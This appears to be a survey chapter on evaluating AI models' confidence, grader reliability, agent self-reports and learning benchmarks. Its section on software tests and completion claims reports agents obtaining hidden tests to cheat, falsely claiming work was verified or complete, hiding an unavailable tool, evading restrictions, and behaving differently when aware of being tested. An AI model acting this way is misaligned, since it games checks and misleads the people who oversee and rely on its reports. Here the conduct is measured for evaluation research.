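Correction can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader of customer-transaction agents reported no defects in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula could not account for any of them because it scales up the reported rate, which was zero.

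### Measuring calibration takes more labels

A calibration test needs to measure accuracy in every confidence group. If accuracy is about 80% in each of five groups, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 256 labels per group, or 1,280 in total. Accepting a standard error of five percentage points reduces the total to 320.

The best way to divide the labels among groups also depends on the goal. Dividing them in proportion to group size works well for estimating overall accuracy, but a group with 1% of the answers would get only two of 200 labels. Dividing them equally gives a much better estimate of the system's accuracy at each confidence level.

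The tester then has to weight the labels when calculating an overall score. If people check 50 of 1,000 high-confidence answers and 50 of 100 low-confidence ones, each high-confidence label should count as 20 answers and each low-confidence label as two. Without weights, the Brier score would be calculated as if the system had been unsure of half its answers.

Estimating AUROC also requires enough wrong answers. If a system is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 of its answers would contain only about ten wrong ones.

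### Errors linked to confidence

Grader errors unrelated to confidence mostly make discrimination look worse than it is. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each label has a chance *p* of being wrong, an AUROC of *A* becomes *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. With 10% of labels wrong, 0.80 falls to 0.74. This calculation fits a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers are right, the same error rate means that half of those marked wrong are actually right, and the AUROC falls to about 0.65.

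Grading errors linked to confidence are more dangerous because they can make a system look better. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had judged correct and added phrases such as "I'm not sure". As a grader, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without such phrases but only 47.8% with them. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. The phrases didn't sway human judges. These graders are old, but the experiment shows that a grader can penalise a system for admitting doubt.

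Suppose a grader marks the 100 answers in the running example correctly, except that it rejects half of the right answers given at 60% confidence because they sound hesitant.

| | True outcomes | Grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 90% confidence | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Right at 60% confidence | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.206 | 0.226 |
| AUROC | 0.665 | 0.771 |

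The system now looks worse calibrated but much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting for the grader's error rates gives the right overall accuracy but the wrong accuracy within each confidence group. Across all the answers, the grader's sensitivity is 58/68 and its false-positive rate is zero, so the corrected overall accuracy is the true 68%. The same correction within each group gives 94% and 29%, when the true figures are 80% and 50%. The tester has to measure the grader's error rates separately in each group, which again takes more human labels.

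Newer studies have found related weaknesses. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted graders' verdicts by 8 to 14 percentage points under one grading prompt but by two points or less under another. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that an ordinary plausible explanation shifted judgements about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion. If a system writes fuller explanations when it is confident, a grader swayed by explanations could make that confidence look better justified than it is.

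A grader can be sensitive to tone even if its probabilities are well calibrated. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased.

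As with human raters, the simplest precaution is to hide the stated confidence and any hedging or explanation from the grader. This is harder with long answers, where a word such as "probably" may be part of the claim.

### Length and wording

Software that compares wording can create the same problem. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied confidence measures, including some based on token probabilities. A long answer usually has a low total probability because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Some word-overlap scores also penalise long answers, so the confidence measure appears to predict which answers are wrong partly because it and the overlap score both depend on length.

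Answer length alone was a competitive confidence measure under word-overlap marking, but it came last when models graded the answers. Of the marking methods compared, model graders agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. The researchers still recommend checking graders against people on each new task, and warn that vocabulary or writing style could have a similar effect on stated confidence.

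Marking errors can also lead a tester to choose the wrong confidence method. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared models' stated confidence with recalibrated versions of it. They first marked answers by exact match with a reference list, which rejected 42% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. On 141 answers, the methods chosen this way improved on the original confidence's Brier score by 0.239 under exact match, but were 0.103 worse under human labels. On a second set of questions, they were only 0.017 worse under human labels, which could be due to chance.

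When two methods of setting confidence are compared by squared error, a grading mistake shifts the result in proportion to the difference between their confidence values for that answer. In one case, a right answer was marked wrong when the original confidence was 1.00 and the recalibrated value was 0.72. This shifted the difference in squared error by 2 × (1.00 − 0.72) = 0.56 in favour of the recalibrated value. The same mistake would have had no effect if the two values had been equal. A grader's average error rate therefore isn't enough to predict whether its labels will show the right method to be better.

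Using several graders helps with some of these errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate the AUROC separately with each grader and average the results, and four graders roughly halved the random variation. They also show why the tester should choose the graders before seeing any results. They could raise the share of datasets on which one confidence measure ranked in the top three from 12.5% to 44.4% by picking the marking method that most favoured that measure.

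Averaging the verdicts of several graders can't remove mistakes they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of the 84 confident errors made by another grader.

### Graders with an answer key

Model grading is most reliable when the question has one correct answer and the grader has it. In one comparison in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), balanced accuracy was 0.919 when the grader had the reference answer and 0.645 when it had neither the reference nor relevant background knowledge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that a grader marks correctly, and 0.5 is chance. A reference made grading worse when it was only one of many acceptable answers, because the grader then rejected correct sentences.

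A grader that relies on an answer key also underrates correct answers that the key omits. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset labelled wrong but people judged factually correct. Graders that saw only the answer key gave them average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders with independently retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. But on answers that the dataset labelled correct, a simple comparison with the key was more accurate than the researchers' fact-based grader.

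A model can mark answers wrongly even when it has a correct key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that graders often depart from the supplied answer when it conflicts with what they have learned. People should therefore check a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers in every confidence group, including answers graded with the key. They should check accepted answers especially carefully when the grader is a small model, because *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small graders were wrong answers they had accepted.

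## Testing agents before, during and after a task

When an agent repairs a program or tidies a simulated kitchen, the tester has to examine the result by running software tests, reading the simulator's records or asking a person to review the work, because there is no short answer to mark.

The agent can also report before, during and after the task. A forecast helps someone decide whether to hand over the task, a progress judgement can help them decide when to step in, and a claim of completion affects whether anyone checks the result. The tester can compare forecasts and completion claims with the finished work, but needs a record of every step to check a progress judgement, because it concerns the state of the task at that moment.

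### Estimates on 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before, during and after work on 100 tasks they picked at random from SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires an agent to change existing software, by an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three leading models of early 2026 attempted every task, and software tests decided whether they succeeded.

A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the task, it could read the task description and the code but could not run or change anything. After the task, a reviewing agent read the finished patch (the set of code changes). In a second version of the review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

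| Model and success rate | Time of estimate | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After a bug search | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After a bug search | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
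| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After a bug search | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The averages for the forecasts and the bug searches equal the success rate plus the published overconfidence. All nine averages are far too high. Always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than every score in the table.

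The forecasts had a higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews for all three models, even though the forecasting agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one task, the forecasting agent put the chance of success at 45% because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a browser setting without looking it up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

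The evidence for this pattern is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlapped about as much. If there were no real difference, the forecasts would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight. The agents also had no results from earlier tasks to learn from, so the study can't show whether forecasts improve with experience.

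During the work, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. The average must have matched its actual success rate of 27% at some point between the last two, but at both of those points its estimates barely distinguished successes from failures (AUROC 0.52). Its confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, that could be chance.

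### What the search for bugs changed

Every model had its best ECE when it looked for bugs, but the reasons differed between models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed. When the true success rate is low, lowering every estimate automatically improves calibration. Lowering them all by about the same amount barely changes their order, so GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC did not improve.

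A tester could have got the same benefit without a second review. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's ordinary estimates with a standard formula, which cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This drop overstates the improvement, because the original estimates hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones and the formula probably moved most of them close to a constant 35%.

The search seems to have helped the other two models distinguish failed patches from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, so their AUROC rose. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a failed one-line patch that was meant to add a field to a library catalogue's search results. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave 25%. However, neither model's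 difference was statistically significant, and the more careful review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

A second opinion from another model may not help much either. All three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Part of both differences may have been justified, because GPT's patches passed more often in the main experiment. The reviewers were overconfident about both models' patches.

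### Household tasks in a simulator

Software tests usually run at the end of a task, but a simulator can record what is true after every action. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these records to check an agent's reports throughout a task. Their benchmark has 41,321 tasks in simulated indoor scenes, ranging from waving a hand to washing one's face and then eating bread. They tested eight models on a sample of 100 tasks, for 800 runs in total.

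After each action, the model receives an image from the agent's viewpoint and a text description of the visible objects and the agent's own state. It gives four kinds of report, each with a confidence figure:

- a forecast of which requirements it will meet, made before starting and updated during the task
- a list of the requirements it has met so far
- a judgement of whether its last action caused progress, no change or regression
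- a final review of which requirements it met

If the task is to put a key on a table, picking up the key is progress and dropping it on the way is regression. A list of requirements counts as correct only if it matches the simulator's list exactly, so a list with one omission scores the same as one that is entirely wrong.

A model could do well on such a test by assuming that every action worked. To prevent this, the researchers planted 17 kinds of failure, such as a door that does not respond or an object that slips from the agent's hand. The model gets no error message, so it has to notice the failure in the next image or description. Runs averaged slightly less than one planted failure, and 49.1% had none.

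As a task went on, the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but their judgements of current progress became less accurate. Late in a task, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The early judgements were easier because a model that has just started has usually met no requirements, so "none" is usually the right answer. Testers should therefore compare the judgements at each stage with a baseline that always answers "none".

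### False progress and missed regressions

Yang and colleagues found two common errors in the judgements of single actions. The first is reporting progress when nothing relevant has changed. One agent picked up an aubergine and ate it, and the model reported with 96% confidence that this was progress towards eating bread. Mistaking the object accounted for 71.3% of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports and 66.7% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the most common cause, at 53.6%, was acting on a relevant object without meeting the task's conditions. The simulator identified the false reports, but GPT-6.1 Sol, also one of the models tested, sorted them by cause. People would need to check a sample of its classifications before relying on these percentages.

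The second error is missing a regression. DeepSeek picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. The mop then fell, and the model reported no change, again with 99% confidence, because the stain was still there and the agent still had to sit down. In another run, the agent dropped some bread. The model inferred from the empty hand that the agent had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent was as hungry as before.

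When a model revised its forecast after a false report of progress, its predicted completion rose by 30.6 points on average and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Most revisions raised accuracy, by 36.4 to 58.7 points depending on the model, but revisions were rare. The models left their forecast unchanged in 87.5% of consecutive reports, and 90.9% of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

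The table compares calibration before and after the task, and shows how well confidence separated correct reports from incorrect ones during it.

| Model | ECE, forecast before | ECE, review after | AUROC, current progress | AUROC, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
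| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Every model's confidence was less informative about its last action than about its overall progress. Recalibration could hide this weakness. After Yang and colleagues recalibrated Gemini's confidence in its judgements of single actions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.20 to 0.0003. But all the corrected values were in one group, so a user still could not have told which reports to doubt.

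For all eight models, the review after the task was more accurate than the forecast before it. This study and the coding study measured different things, though their results seem to conflict. A robot agent that failed and said so was counted as giving a correct report, whereas Kaddour and colleagues measured how well estimates ranked successes above failures. The evidence also differed, because the agent in the simulator saw the results of its actions, while the coding reviewer could read the patch but not run it.

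A simulator's records are exact, but people still choose what counts as success. In one task, the agent had to be within 120 centimetres of a seat before climbing onto it, and a different limit would have changed which reports were correct. Some of the planted failures were also hard to see, for example when only part of a door was in view, so even a careful observer could have missed them.

### When software tests are wrong

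A software test runs the changed program and compares its behaviour with what the test's author expected. A wrong patch can pass if no test covers the case it breaks, and a good patch can fail if the tests require something the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

Kaddour and colleagues used the test results to decide whether each patch was correct. By that measure, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, but it had estimated 73%. Faulty tests could explain the whole gap only if they had rejected about 38 good patches, more than half of the 65 that failed, so they are unlikely to account for all of the overconfidence.

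Mistakes in the tests could distort AUROC more easily than average overconfidence. Suppose an agent writes 30 good patches and 70 bad ones, and a reviewer's estimates separate them with an AUROC of 0.70. If the tests reject six of the good patches and accept six of the bad ones, the measured success rate is still 30%, so the average overconfidence stays the same. But if these mistakes are unrelated to the estimates, the measured AUROC falls to about 0.64. That drop is as large as some of the differences between methods in the coding study.

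The wording of the request also matters here, because the reviewing agent estimated whether a patch was correct, but its score depended on whether the patch passed the tests. Checking whether the software works requires people to read the task, run the program and judge the result without seeing the agent's estimate or the test results. As with answer keys, they should review a random sample of passes as well as failures.

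An agent can also pass by cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. During training, Anthropic used another model to look for attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. That model flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for the models compared on the same tasks. Few attempts succeeded. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes. Still, a tester who sees only the test results can't tell such a pass from a real one.

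### Developers' tests of completion claims

Testers usually judge an agent's final reports by counting the false statements in them. Anthropic screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared with earlier models, its automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates are far below the 37% of reports with a false or unsupported claim in the study of real coding sessions described earlier. The two measures come from different tasks. They also count different things, because Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions. Nobody can work out the true rate without knowing how many false reports the classifier misses. If it flagged no accurate reports but caught only one false report in ten, the true rate for Mythos 5.1 would be 1.8%.

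Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it set up situations and Mythos 5 judged the results. Mythos 5.1 scored better than earlier models on false claims of completion. The judge scored this even in conversations with little to complete, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Experts at Anthropic read hundreds of transcripts for the wider assessment, but the company does not report how often people agreed with the automated labels on these two measures.

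OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use tasks chosen to lead a model to misreport its work. One test counts misleading statements in the final report on a coding task, such as a false claim to have verified the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times GPT-6 Astra's. In another test, the task required a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI left out the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such behaviour, so these results don't show how often users encounter it.

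For a more realistic comparison, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor gave low-severity flags to 13.62% of Astra's continuations and 19.46% of Sol's. The monitor flagged overstated success, but also other behaviour such as seeking passwords and evading restrictions, so the percentages are not rates of false reporting. OpenAI says that the monitor's highest severity level had only ever appeared as a false positive or in artificial tests, which implies that someone reviewed those cases, but it doesn't describe a similar check for the lower levels.

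Rates like these also mix honesty with ability, because a model can falsely claim success only when it has failed. Suppose one model fails 10 of 100 tasks and claims success on 5 of those failures, while another fails 50 and claims success on 10 of them. The first makes fewer false claims, but it misreports half of its failures, compared with a fifth for the second. A benchmark should report false claims both as a share of all tasks and as a share of failed tasks.

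A model may also report more honestly when it recognises a test. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's judge concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's simulated sessions, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

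Records of real work avoid that problem. A tester can draw a random sample of closing reports, including ones that no classifier flagged, and have people compare each claim with the log of the agent's actions. The log shows whether the agent ran the tests it says it ran. Someone still has to try the finished program to find out whether it does what its user wanted.

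## Testing whether a system learns from experience

An agent may do better on its tenth task than on its first because it learned from earlier tasks, because the tenth task was easier, or because it was lucky. To show adaptive learning, a tester has to rule out the last two explanations.

### Ruling out other explanations

Prior knowledge is the hardest to exclude. An agent that gets better at booking flights on a website may only be drawing on training data about such websites. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 20 invented text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion, but hard work does not. An agent can discover this only by trying things and reading the game's replies.

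Extra attempts can also make an agent appear to learn. Suppose an agent learns nothing, and its score in each episode (one complete play of a game) is a random number from 0 to 100. Its best score will average 50 after one episode, 83 after five and 91 after ten. A tester should therefore compare average scores early and late in the series rather than track the best score so far.

In a no-memory control, the same system plays the same series of episodes, but the tester deletes its record after each one. If its scores still rise, the cause must be something other than memory, such as easier episodes towards the end.

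An agent can also improve by memorising the moves that won last time. To check for this, the tester can change the characters, objects or layout between episodes while keeping the underlying rule the same. Only an agent that has learned the rule should then keep improving.

New learning may also displace old skills, even if the model's weights never change, because some harnesses delete the oldest part of a record when it gets too long. To check for this, the tester can teach the agent one game, then several others, and then return to the first. If the agent scores 30 on the first game without memory, 70 after learning it and 50 on its return, it has kept half of what it gained. Learn2Play Bench does not include such a check, because each of its trials covers a single game.

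### Learning gain and learning slope

Li and colleagues measure improvement in two ways. Learning gain is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few:

Gain = average of last *k* scores − average of first *k* scores

They use three episodes at each end of a ten-episode series and two at each end of a five-episode series. Learning slope, measured in points per episode, is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores. It includes the middle episodes too, so one odd result at either end affects it less.

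Both measures can underrate a fast learner, as three invented agents show.

| Agent | Scores in five episodes | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns gradually | 20, 30, 50, 60, 60 | 44 | 35 | 11 |
| Learns after one episode | 20, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| Good from the start | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent reached a score of 60 two episodes before the first, but its gain and slope are lower because its good scores began early. The third agent may have already known the rule or worked it out during the first episode. Gain and slope can't distinguish these cases, so a tester should also publish the score for every episode.

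### Eleven models on Learn2Play Bench

Li and colleagues tested 11 models in OpenCode, a harness that lets a model run commands and keep files. In each game, the model reads a description of the situation, chooses from a list of valid actions and sees what happens. The software scores each episode when it ends, and the researchers convert the scores to a common scale. They ran three trials of every game, with five episodes for most games and ten for the five hardest. Those five games count for half of the overall result.

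The table gives some of the results, with two groups of students for comparison. The average peak is the best score in each trial, averaged over trials and games.

| Player | Average peak | Average score | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
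| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Best five students on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest scores, but Qwen had the largest gain and the steepest slope. This does not necessarily make Qwen the better learner. Assuming both models' scores rose evenly, Opus 5.5 averaged about 50 in its early episodes and Qwen about 39, so Qwen had more room to improve. Opus 5.5 may also have learned more within its first episodes, which the gain does not measure.

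Some models improved little because they ignored feedback. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to work out his tastes from which ones he accepts. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu. Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next.

Knowing the rules was not always enough to score well. In a game about assigning hotel guests to safe rooms, Opus 5 stated the taboos correctly but assigned rooms without planning ahead, which left no safe room for a later guest. In the next episode, it saved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. A tester who saw only the earlier episode's low score might have concluded that the model had not yet learned the rules.

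### What memory adds

To study the effect of memory, Li and colleagues held the model fixed and changed what it carried from one episode to the next.

| Carried to the next episode | Kimi K3 average | Kimi K3 gain | Opus 5 average | Opus 5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| The full record of play | 48.0 | 16.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Short written lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 14.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 |
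| A bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 8.3 | 45.3 | 12.3 |
| A revised prompt and program (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 1.8 | 51.3 | 9.4 |
| Workflows from successful episodes (AWM) | 37.0 | 4.8 | 37.8 | 0.7 |

The no-memory control is the strongest evidence that the models learned. Opus 5's scores fell by 5.1 points when it remembered nothing and rose by 11.4 when it kept the full record, so memory appears to account for a difference of 16.5 points. For Kimi K3 the difference was 16.6 points, although it gained more with memory.

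The control also gives a rough idea of the noise. A model without memory can't learn from earlier episodes, so its gain should be near zero unless the later episodes are easier or harder. Kimi K3's gain without memory was near zero, but Opus 5's was five points from zero. Qwen's lead of 2.2 points over Opus 5.5 in learning gain is therefore too small to take seriously.

Li and colleagues argue that a full record can support better learning than a summary, because a summary can turn a mistaken guess into a fixed rule. In their example, from a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed and EvoTest added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Kimi K3's scores support the argument, since it did best overall with the full record. But Opus 5 had a higher average with EvoTest, and a slightly larger gain with ReasoningBank, than with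 the full record.

OpenCode did better than any of these methods. With Opus 5, it averaged 53.8, with a gain of 21.3. It lets the model decide when to look back at its notes, run a calculation or check a plan, whereas the other methods follow preset steps.

Replacing OpenCode with the developer's own harness raised scores again. GPT-5.6 Sol's average peak was 57.0 in OpenCode, eighth among the 11 models, and 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex, which would have put it fourth. Its gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. Li and colleagues suggest that developers train their models in these harnesses and design the harnesses around what the models can do. A ranking of models in one shared harness may therefore partly reflect how well each model suits that harness.

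### Keeping the rule and changing the game

Half of the games change their visible details in every episode. Li and colleagues measured the effect by also running versions of these games in which nothing changed and comparing the learning slopes over ten episodes.

| Model in OpenCode | Same details | Changed details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
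| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Of the seven models, Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the games' details stayed the same but ranked sixth when they changed. Qwen ranked last when the details stayed the same and first when they changed. In a game about winning over bosses, one Opus 5 run applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. A benchmark that repeated identical games would have ranked Sonnet 5 above models that were better at applying a rule to a new situation.

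### Comparing agents with the best people

Li and colleagues recruited college students to play the same games, with 21 to 30 people on each. They report that the best human players reached higher peaks than any agent. However, the "best player" is whichever student had the highest peak on each game, so it may combine the results of up to 20 people.

This selection makes the comparison unfair to the agents. A model's figure is its average peak over three trials, while the human figure is the best of 21 to 30. If people's peaks follow a normal curve, the best of 25 will be about two standard deviations above the average, even if they differ only by luck. With a standard deviation of 10 points, selection alone would add about 20 points to the human figure. The best students led Opus 5.5 by 4.2 points, and their average score over all episodes was 7.5 points lower than the model's.

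A fairer comparison would use the average of everyone who played, which Li and colleagues report in an appendix, or select the best of an equal number of agent runs. The same problem affects their evidence about how people learn. Immediately after a drop in score, the top three students beat their previous best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. People chosen for their high peaks must have set a high personal best at some point, so the selection could explain part of this difference.

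People seemed to vary their play more than the agents did. In games that stayed the same, the average similarity between the actions in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents. In one run, Opus 5 concluded that it could not make more valuable gems and kept repeating the same recipes. The agents did better in games that required long sequences of steps or exact calculation. Some students tested less in later episodes of a game about inferring hidden rules, so their scores may partly reflect how much effort they were willing to make.

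### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an annual AI competition. It measures how many actions a system needs to solve a game the first time it plays, so a system that immediately works out the rules gets full credit. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

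According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the developers ran a million random steps on each game to check that random play would not solve any level beyond the introductory one. They also left words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games, and kept most of the games private.

The score for a level depends on *h*, a human baseline number of actions, and *a*, the number the AI system took:

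Level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it earns 25%. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. The foundation squared the ratio of the human baseline to the system's action count so that slow solutions would earn little credit. A system can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which can make up for a weaker result on another level of the same game.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels at human efficiency but doesn't complete the other two earns 6/15, or 40%.

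To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible because such a slow solution would earn at most 4%. But a system that explores the first level slowly might use what it learns to complete the later, more valuable levels efficiently, and stopping it early prevents that.

### The human baseline

The foundation set the baseline by paying members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game and no instructions beyond those the AI systems received. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two solved every level.

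The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was originally the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it was changing this to the median player's number. A baseline close to the best human result partly measured luck, because on at least one level an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, however well the person played afterwards.

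That change and a higher limit on level scores raised results by only about half a percentage point. The change could have mattered far more for a system close to human efficiency. For example, if the baseline on a level moved from 10 actions to 14, a system that took 14 would score 100% instead of 51% without playing any differently.

The median includes only the people who completed the level. Across the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. On one game, only two of 14 succeeded. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player, who does better than a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

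### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once leading models have understood a game, they now tend to play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games.

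The foundation released its latest results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores for several newer models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not stated |

Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness, but ARC Prize's own list of results puts GPT-6.2 first, with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. Although the list does not name the harness, its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores. The order of the two leading models therefore probably depends on the harness.

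The foundation's competition for systems that run offline had separate results, and Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The system tested ideas with short bursts of actions, then wrote down the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any reusable scripts. Its weights did not change in response to the test games, so anything it learned during a game was stored only in its files and its current input.

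### What the harness contributes

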